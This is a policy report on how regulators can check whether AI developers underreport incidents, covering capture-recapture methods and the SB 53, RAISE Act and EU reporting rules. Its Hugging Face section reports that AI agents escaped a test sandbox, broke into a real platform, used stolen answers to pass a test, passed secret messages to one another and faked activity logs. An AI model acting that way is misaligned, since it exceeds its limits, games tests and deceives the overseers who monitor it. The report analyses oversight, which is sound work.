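# Verifying self-reported AI incidents and deterring underreporting

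## Incident reports and how they can be incomplete

An incident report is an account of a harmful or dangerous event that a company sends to a public authority. Regulators in older industries have collected such reports for decades. In the United States, aircraft operators report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, and doctors and vaccine makers report illness after vaccination to a database that two federal health agencies jointly run. Lawmakers have begun to place the same kind of duty on AI developers through laws such as California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, and the European Union's AI Act. Reports under these laws are usually self-reports, written by the company whose product or conduct is at issue.

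*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that the state's governor requested, describes what a government gains from incident reporting. Officials learn of harms that nobody foresaw, because the reporting duty can cover bad outcomes in general instead of a fixed list of dangers. They can also warn other companies whose systems share the weakness. The burden on companies is fairly light, since they have paperwork only after something has gone wrong. The study also presents reporting as a way to narrow the gap between what developers know and what the government knows, but the government has to rely on the developers themselves for the reports.

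AI developers know far more about their incidents than outsiders do. A developer has the activity logs, the full documentation of its system and a record of which tools the system could use. As *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, outsiders cannot analyse an incident while those records stay inside the company. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of AI misbehaviour, adds that the company also decides how to label an event and when to disclose it. Public evidence is a poor substitute for internal records. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gathered posts on X in which users described AI systems deceiving them or working against them, and concluded that the true rate was almost certainly higher than the posts showed. Nobody could determine how much higher without the developers' internal monitoring data.

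An authority that has received three incident reports cannot tell from them whether there were three incidents or thirty. Completeness is the share of reportable incidents that companies reported, and the underreporting rate is one minus completeness. Criminologists call the events that never enter the official record the "dark figure". Lemieux and Abouzeid take the term from a 1967 article on crime statistics by Albert Biderman and Albert Reiss, and regard the AI dark figure as built into the record because the public sees only what developers chose to publish.

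### Missing, late, false and thin reports

An incident report can be missing, late, false, or true but not detailed enough to use, and an inspector needs different evidence to show each problem.

An inspector can at least check a false report against the logs. Lateness is harder to establish than it looks, because a deadline usually runs from the day the company learned of the event, and the evidence of that date is in the company's own files. Reporting forms do not always make dates clear. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the European Commission's draft templates ask for a start date, an end date and a date of detection without formally defining them, so an "end date" could be the day engineers fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

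An incident report can be accurate but too vague for the authority to act on. For example, it might state only that a model behaved unexpectedly during a test and that staff corrected the problem. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open-ended questions with too little guidance can produce such uninformative reports. A vague report is also safer than a false one for a company that would rather not explain an incident, because everything in it may be true.

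If a company files no report, the inspector has no document to examine. The inspector has to discover the incident some other way and then show that the company knew of it.

### From event to filing

When an incident goes unreported, the reason often has nothing to do with concealment. For it to be reported, the company has to notice it, someone there has to judge that the law makes it reportable, and someone has to file the report. Completeness, the share of reportable incidents that are reported, is the product of the shares that pass each step, each measured among the incidents that passed the step before. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic for 100 incidents that the law makes reportable.

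| Step | Share that passes | Incidents left | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company notices | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Someone judges it reportable | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| Someone files | 70% | 21 | 9 |

Completeness is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21, or 21%, so 79 of the 100 incidents never reach the authority. Only 9 of those 79 are incidents that staff knew were reportable and did not report. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel for incidents on their way into public databases, with biases that "compound multiplicatively". One filter in that funnel also matters inside companies, where somebody has to recognise a harm as an AI failure and not put it down to a careless user or an ordinary software fault.

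Some evidence suggests that detecting incidents is a bottleneck in reporting them. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. That figure covers only incidents that were eventually detected, so it doesn't show how many went unnoticed, but it does show how much a company would miss if it relied on its monitors alone. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of the AI incidents disclosed in 2026.

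Penalties for non-reporting mainly affect the staff who classify and file incidents. Suppose fines work perfectly, so that staff classify every noticed incident correctly and report all of them. Completeness in the example then rises from 21% to 60% but no further, because the company doesn't know about the other 40 incidents. Fines may also lead companies to notice fewer incidents. A company that must report whatever it sees, and is punished only for what it knew, has a reason to monitor less. If it cuts its monitoring until it notices 30% of incidents, then classifies 90% of those correctly and files 90% of the correctly classified ones, completeness is about 24%. That is only three points higher than before the fines, even though the compliance staff do their jobs much better. Bommasani and colleagues observe that reports can be accurate only if companies are equipped to monitor for the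 events in question. They also note evidence of low compliance even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines.

### Why a count of reports misleads

The number of reports an authority receives equals the number of reportable incidents multiplied by the share of them that are reported. If a company files 21 reports one year and 42 the next, its systems may have failed twice as often, or its staff may have become twice as good at finding and disclosing failures. A regulator cannot tell which from the count alone. If it treats higher counts as worse, it will penalise companies for candour and reward those that do not look for failures.

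A raw count of incident reports can rise because people report more readily, because use of the systems grows, or because harm occurs more often per use. Mengesha and colleagues separate these three factors, using the example of conversations in which US users raise suicide or self-harm with a chatbot. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers compile mostly from news articles, matching entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and market share data, the researchers estimated that all such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, while those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Database entries therefore grew sixfold while bad responses grew by a factor of 1.7, and the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%. The researchers have only medium confidence in these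 estimates, which rely heavily on one company's data, but the three trends differ too much for the raw count to indicate either the amount of harm or its rate.

News attention can also distort incident counts in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, notes that public excitement about AI raises the number of incidents people submit, while routine use makes each failure less newsworthy. It suspects that underreporting is by far the larger effect. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that "Counts track who publishes". Its largest block of records came from a single independent research site, and vendors with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in it than others. It therefore draws no conclusion about which vendor is riskier.

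### Three ways to measure what is missing

An investigator can compile a list of incidents from sources the company does not control and check how many of them the company reported. Researchers have done a similar check on workplace deaths in Norway, where employers must notify the Labour Inspection Authority when an employee dies in an accident at work. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) used national identity numbers to link the authority's register with death certificates, public compensation claims and private insurance records for 2000–2003. The authority had registered 171 deaths among residents in land-based work, while the four registers together held 246. Its list was therefore 70% complete, and it was still the fullest of the four. An earlier study by the same group had found that the authority missed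 deaths in road traffic, in health and social services and in the military. Since the list was this incomplete even in a rich country with a legal duty to notify, there is little reason to assume that reports of software failures are complete.

AI has nothing like those linked registers, and the existing outside lists of AI incidents come mostly from journalism. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors in their US securities filings. The comparison excluded private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. A filing counted as a match if it mentioned the relevant type of risk, even if it didn't describe the incident. The list of incidents was also incomplete, since it could not include any that the press hadn't covered.

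The US National Crime Victimization Survey asks a sample of about 240,000 people which crimes they have suffered, including those they never reported to the police. Such surveys usually estimate at least twice as much crime as the official figures. A regulator could run a similar confidential survey of the engineers, evaluators and contractors who watch AI systems operate, and compare their answers with what their employers filed. The survey would need to ask for enough detail to avoid counting an event twice when two colleagues describe it. It could expose incidents that staff noticed but the company didn't judge reportable or didn't file. It would find few of the incidents that nobody in the company noticed.

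**Capture-recapture.** This method estimates a total, including cases that appear on no list, from the overlap between two independent lists. The Danish biologist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen used it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord. Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the lengths of the two lists, *m* the number of cases on both, and *N* the unknown total. If the lists are independent, the chance that a case appears on both is the product of the separate chances, (*n*₁/*N*) × (*n*₂/*N*). The observed share on both is *m*/*N*. Setting the two equal and solving gives

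*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m*

Suppose a company has reported 40 incidents, outsiders have found 20 at the same company, and 8 are on both lists. The company reported 8 of the outsiders' 20 incidents, or 40%. If its 40 reports are also 40% of all its incidents, the total is *N* = (40 × 20) / 8 = 100. The two lists together contain 52 different incidents, which leaves about 48 that nobody has recorded.

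In Norway, the formula's estimates were close to the number of deaths found in four registers combined. The inspection authority listed 171 deaths, death certificates listed 141, and 98 deaths appeared in both. The formula gives 171 × 141 / 98, or 246, which is exactly the combined number. Pairing the authority's list with the compensation register gave 265. The exact match makes the formula look slightly more accurate than it is, because deaths absent from all four registers would also be missing from the benchmark.

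One weakness of this method is that its estimates are unstable when the numbers are small. With 6 matches instead of 8, the example would give 133, and with 10 it would give 80. A variant called Chapman's formula, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, gives about 95. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses it to estimate how many infections doctors and laboratories failed to report. No variant can give a reliable estimate from the few grave incidents that a single AI company might have in a year.

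The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Conspicuous incidents are more likely than quiet ones to reach both lists, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose the company in the example really had 180 incidents, 80 conspicuous and 100 quiet. It reports 40 of the conspicuous ones and none of the quiet ones. Outsiders find 20 incidents, 16 conspicuous and 4 quiet. Half of the 16 are also on the company's list, which makes 8 matches. These are the same three numbers as before, so the formula again returns 100, and the company appears to have reported 40% of its incidents when it actually reported 22%.

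The US Bureau of Justice Statistics compared two government lists of killings by police and estimated 7,427 deaths over eight years. For one of the lists, 26 states had relied solely on the news media to identify deaths, and killings that made the news were probably more likely to be on the other list too. To correct for this, Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, measured how strongly such lists depend on each other in five countries where they had three or more. They applied those values to the American data and estimated about 10,000 deaths, roughly half of them on neither list. The correction is reliable only if American record-keeping resembles that of countries such as Colombia and Kosovo.

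A regulator would struggle to estimate how many AI incidents go unreported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as emotional dependency rarely produce a discrete event that anyone could report. The two best-known public databases are also unsuitable for capture-recapture, which estimates the number of missing incidents from the overlap between independent lists. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, held 9,218, but both depend mainly on news articles and probably share many sources. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), an aviation accident dataset, had a more severe form of this problem and abandoned a planned capture-recapture estimate because it had already merged the comparison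 lists into its own data.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If reporters and researchers concentrate on what companies leave out, fewer incidents appear on both lists and the estimate rises. Lum and Ball found that most dependence in practice was positive, which makes the estimate too low, so a two-list figure is better read as a probable minimum. With a third list, analysts can estimate the dependence between pairs of lists, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three. For an AI company, a confidential staff survey could provide the third list.

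### What an AI incident report is supposed to contain

All of these methods depend on agreement about what counts as a reportable incident, and for AI that agreement is not yet close. Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus even on what the reports are for. A report could give an investigator enough detail to work out the cause, or it could simply flag an event that deserves investigation. It could also serve mainly as a data point to help officials see whether models without a certain safeguard are repeatedly involved in accidents. Each purpose calls for different questions. Under the European Commission's template, the initial report needs little information about causes and the final report gives the definitive account, whereas frameworks from the OECD and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology call for detailed categories of cause from the start.

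Researchers also disagree about which incidents should be reported. Those at the Georgetown centre favour mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses, because they think small events can reveal a larger pattern. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because broad criteria in other fields have made important reports hard to find among trivial ones. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

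How to count incidents is also unsettled. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs, or that one model causes across many separate deployments, is one incident or many. If the same fault appears in 10,000 deployments and the developer files a single report, the developer has reported 100% of incidents if the fault counts as one incident, but only 0.01% if each deployment counts separately.

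## What US state laws require and let officials check

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier AI developers to report incidents to the state. California's was the first and has applied since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places extra duties on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI was large.

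### The four reportable events

A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or takes a copy, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
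- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

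Only SB 53's deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the developer would have no duty to report the theft until someone was hurt as a result. The law also leaves "loss of control" and "deceptive techniques" undefined, so the developer has to interpret both when it decides whether to report.

### Deadlines and contents

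The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES, the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to disclose it to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, and the text does not make clear whether a developer that has alerted the police must also report to Cal OES.

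The law does not define discovery either. Discovery could mean the moment an engineer first sees the strange behaviour, or the moment the company's lawyers conclude that the behaviour fits one of the four categories. In a deception case, these could be weeks apart, because someone has to judge whether the event demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe.

A report needs to contain only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A company could meet these requirements in a paragraph, without mentioning the cause or any earlier warnings. If it learns more afterwards, it may amend the report but does not have to.

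Large frontier developers also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. They send these quarterly unless they notify Cal OES in writing of another reasonable schedule. The summaries could help officials notice a missing incident report, for example if a summary described a model evading its monitors and the developer had not reported the incident. But the duty covers only assessments that the company has made. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that without minimum standards for the assessments, a duty of this kind gives companies a reason to skip them or do them less rigorously. SB 53 reduces that incentive somewhat, because it requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses internal-use risk.

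### Who can see the reports

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, through the portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The state could in principle compare these reports with the developers' own, but outsiders rarely see what happens inside a developer. Cal OES also has discretion over whether to review the public's reports, although it must review those from developers.

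Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the state Attorney General may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering risks such as the exposure of trade secrets. The provision allowing this does not mention internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, since assessments of internal use are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security.

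Confidentiality may make companies more willing to write frankly, but it also means that only officials can compare known incidents with the reports companies filed. A journalist who learns of an incident cannot look up whether the company reported it, and a researcher cannot check a public database against the state's list.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so the public will get totals at most. California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first report as due that day and shows none filed so far. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that nothing serious met the definition, or that companies did not report.

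### Penalties and false statements

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same cap applies if the developer fails to publish or send a required document, breaks its own safety framework or makes a prohibited false statement. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Whether $1 million is enough to deter a company of this size depends partly on how likely the state is to find out about a violation.

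The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, although they have the same duty to report. In January, the Institute for Law & AI counted xAI in that group.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban does little to stop a company from leaving incidents unreported, since a company that files nothing has made no statement. It could apply if the company told the public that its models had caused no serious incidents. The Attorney General would then have to show that the claim was false or misleading, and the company could answer that it had reasonably believed the claim.

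### What earlier drafts contained

California nearly adopted stronger checks in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required yearly independent audits from 2026. According to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, a developer would have had to keep the unredacted audit report and give the Attorney General access on request.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes an earlier, broader version of the bill, with fewer conditions on what companies would have to report.

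| | July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of model weights | Reportable in itself | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
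| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Who receives reports | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Assessments of internal-use risk | Published | Confidential summaries |

The committee proposed adding yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow, but the bill no longer included them by September. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the cuts and explains that they were meant to address opponents' concerns. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. The bill also no longer let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, it required the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the Legislature each year. The good-faith exception for false statements was also added late.

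The final text requires fewer reports than the July draft and gives the state less ability to check them, although the lower casualty threshold broadened the bill.

### What Cal OES can do

Under SB 53, Cal OES mainly receives information. It runs the reporting channels, reviews submissions, may pass incident reports to other authorities and writes the annual report. The act does not let it inspect a developer's premises, demand activity logs or interview staff. Cal OES can ask for more detail if a report is vague, but the act does not require the developer to answer.

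Cal OES's only rulemaking power under the act is to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. That standard does not have to require reports to California, so the state could stop receiving reports if Cal OES uses this power. Cal OES cannot issue a rule to clarify what "loss of control" means or to require a fuller incident form.

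SB 53 also does not require companies to preserve evidence of incidents. Its only retention rule requires a developer that redacts part of a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator looking into an incident a year later might find that the company had deleted the relevant logs under its ordinary policies.

### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

The breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was the first prominent test of the definition. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability and broken into the platform's systems. No one was physically injured and the financial harm was limited, so only the deception category could apply.

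Arnold and Llerena, writing that month, went through its conditions one by one. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI by bypassing its restrictions and trying to pass its test with stolen answers. On another reading, the agents had used every available means to solve the task, and it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide what they did. The exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on a set task in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was that the event demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and they considered the breach far from mass injury or damage on the scale the law describes. They concluded that the duty to report was unclear and arguably absent.

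KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* was more definite, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, and a hacking test is not obviously one.

Later evidence strengthened the case for deception. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, outside investigators reported in August that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is a fairly plain example of deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring. A lawyer could reasonably argue either side on catastrophic risk. The agents had carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded their developer's control, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of conduct.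 They had not caused harm on a catastrophic scale, but the deception category requires only evidence of increased risk.

Cal OES concluded that SB 53 did not require the breach to be reported. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". An agency spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A narrow duty to report fits Bommasani and colleagues' advice to avoid a flood of trivial reports. But this breach was not trivial, and SB 53 gave Cal OES no power to obtain the records that might have shown whether its conclusion was right.

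Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires a company to know too much before it reports. Investigators often need detailed evidence to decide whether a model was deceptive or whether an event points to greater danger, and incident reports are supposed to help supply that evidence. They would instead require a report when an event was unexpected, revealed advanced capabilities in a dangerous field or exposed a failure of safety or security. They argue that the state could require many more reports without adding much burden because the existing ones are so short.

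Even if OpenAI had been required to report, officials would have learned little from the required contents. SB 53 requires none of the details that Arnold and Llerena list as still unknown in July, such as how difficult the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and whether it had seen similar behaviour before.

The narrow definition also makes it hard to judge compliance. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when the law passed. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," she added. According to Mission Local, the law did not cover the unauthorised intrusions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed after OpenAI's, or the earlier hijacking of a German website by OpenAI agents. If no event in 2026 met the definition,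 companies that reported nothing complied fully, and the state had to learn of these incidents from company announcements and the press.

### Proposals to widen the duty

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had not backed until after Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. This monitoring could reveal incidents that companies would otherwise miss.

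OpenAI, however, defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would qualify. An incident in which a model escaped its test environment but stayed within its developer's network probably would not, and outsiders are least likely to discover incidents of that kind.

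Newsom responded with an executive order on 18 September. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that the order directed officials to recommend, among other things, how to change the definition to cover loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of the measures under study, including outside safety evaluators, resembled parts of the bill he vetoed two years earlier.

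California had already passed two laws that month to make more outside checkers available. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the order requires the state to publish criteria for the independent organisations by 1 May 2027 and to complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027.

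Two sets of recommendations followed in November. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen its capacity for independent assessment. They describe SB 53's approach as trusting companies to manage risks while empowering government bodies to verify what they claim. The act only partly fits that description, because Cal OES receives the companies' accounts but SB 53 gives it no power to demand the evidence behind them.

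California's own plan, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, would go further towards verification. The Government Operations Agency wrote it in consultation with Cal OES and four outside experts. The Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), presents the plan's main proposals as wider incident reporting, mandatory independent oversight and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. The deadline for most reports would fall from 15 days to two.

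The plan would also give officials evidence that companies do not write themselves. State-licensed evaluators would have access to the people and information they needed, and the state would see their findings unredacted. Officials could then compare an evaluator's account of a model's behaviour with the developer's incident reports. The value of that comparison depends on the evaluator's independence. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, telling a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. One option in the plan is for the state to assign evaluators itself, so that companies would no longer choose their own.

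None of this was law in early December 2026, and SB 53's reporting duty remained as enacted. The Legislature returns on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with it quickly on "full incident reporting", but an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. Wiblin describes two faster routes. An urgency measure takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

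### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original bill in December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that brought much of it into line with California's law. But New York gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

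New York's faster report does not have to contain more information than California's. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the same four items that California requires, including the "short and plain statement". California, New York and Illinois also define a critical safety incident the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena, so the dispute over the Hugging Face breach could recur in all three states.

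New York will have an authority with broader powers. The RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules. According to Davis Polk, another law firm, the office will administer the act and enforce certain provisions against large frontier developers, while the state Attorney General can enforce others. Private citizens cannot sue under the act. Hochul's announcement in December 2025 put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is three times the California maximum.

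The New York office could use rulemaking to settle some of the ambiguities that California has to send back to its Legislature. Depending on how far the power extends, the office might explain when an incident counts as discovered or issue guidance on deception. But the power to write rules does not by itself give officials access to a company's records, and officials could not identify missing reports from clearer rules alone.

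Illinois went further in 2026 by passing SB 315, the first US law to require third-party safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California had dropped such a requirement from SB 53 a year earlier. An auditor with access to internal records could find an incident the company had not reported, while a state official reading only the company's filings could not. An audit that sampled activity logs would be much more likely to find one than an audit of written procedures. The shared definition limits the Illinois audits too, because an auditor who found another breach like Hugging Face's might agree with the company that the law did not require a report.

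### Subpoenas from other authorities

Some officials can already compel AI companies to hand over records under laws that are not specific to AI. California's Government Code lets the Attorney General subpoena documents and witnesses during an investigation, before filing a lawsuit, and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. New York's Attorney General has similar powers when investigating repeated fraud or illegality in business. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach and sued OpenAI over it in November 2026.

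The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has also used its general powers to seek information from AI companies. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection investigation, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

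Investigators can use these powers to obtain the logs and internal messages that SB 53 doesn't require companies to hand over. They could then establish when staff discovered an incident, or find earlier incidents that nobody reported. But these powers are a poor substitute for routine checking. The FTC is looking into whether companies treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, and a company can fail to report an incident to California without doing either. A state attorney general investigates selected cases, usually after something has drawn attention to them. The Hugging Face investigation, for example, followed public disclosures by the victim and OpenAI. An incident unknown outside the company would probably not have prompted an investigation.

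### The federal model for cyber incidents

A federal law on cyberattacks shows how a legislature can connect a duty to report with a power to investigate silence. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, known as CIRCIA, applies to companies in sectors such as energy, finance and communications. It requires them to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours, to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). If CISA has reason to believe that a company should have reported and did not, it can proceed in steps:

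1. CISA asks the company for information about the suspected incident.
2. If the company has not given an adequate answer after 72 hours, CISA can issue a subpoena.
3. If the company does not comply, CISA can refer the matter to the US Attorney General, who can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena.
4. The court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

CISA can begin an inquiry based on press coverage or information that another part of the government already holds, without proof of a violation. The act also gives companies a reason to report before CISA asks. It restricts how regulators and private litigants can use reports filed as required, but lets CISA pass subpoenaed information to prosecutors and regulators if that information suggests grounds for action.

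With powers over AI incidents equivalent to those in CIRCIA, Cal OES could have asked OpenAI for its records in July and subpoenaed them within days if the company's response was inadequate. It could have done this even while OpenAI disputed that the breach was reportable, because CIRCIA allows subpoenas for the information needed to decide whether a reportable incident took place. But officials need a lead before they can use these powers. Hugging Face did not identify OpenAI as the source when it announced the attack on 16 July, so Cal OES would not have known which company to ask until OpenAI came forward five days later.

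CIRCIA's reporting duties apply only once CISA's final rule is in force. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026. The act concerns attacks on a company's own systems, so it would suit reporting by the victim of an AI agent's intrusion better than reporting by the agent's developer.

No federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents when Newsom issued the September order, as Random Lengths News noted, and President Trump had rejected calls for new safety regulation. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill, which is before Congress, would make developers of advanced AI join a federal evaluation programme and hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights on request. Violations would cost at least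 $1 million a day. The bill focuses on evaluating models before deployment, so officials would still need a separate incident-reporting duty to determine which events a company should have disclosed.

Another proposal, a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, would override some state AI laws. Politico published it in October 2026. Anthropic said the wording on overriding state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite that part. Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override California's rules soon, given public hostility to AI, and considers a court challenge the greater risk. Any federal bill not passed before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

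## What EU law requires and lets officials check

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two duties to report incidents, each to a different authority. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. A provider is whoever develops a system or model and places it on the market. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit decisions, policing and critical infrastructure, and those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

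Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. These providers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

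### What counts as a serious incident

Both duties concern a "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025).

- A person dies or suffers serious harm to their health.
- Critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption.
- Someone breaches obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights.
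- Property or the environment suffers serious harm.

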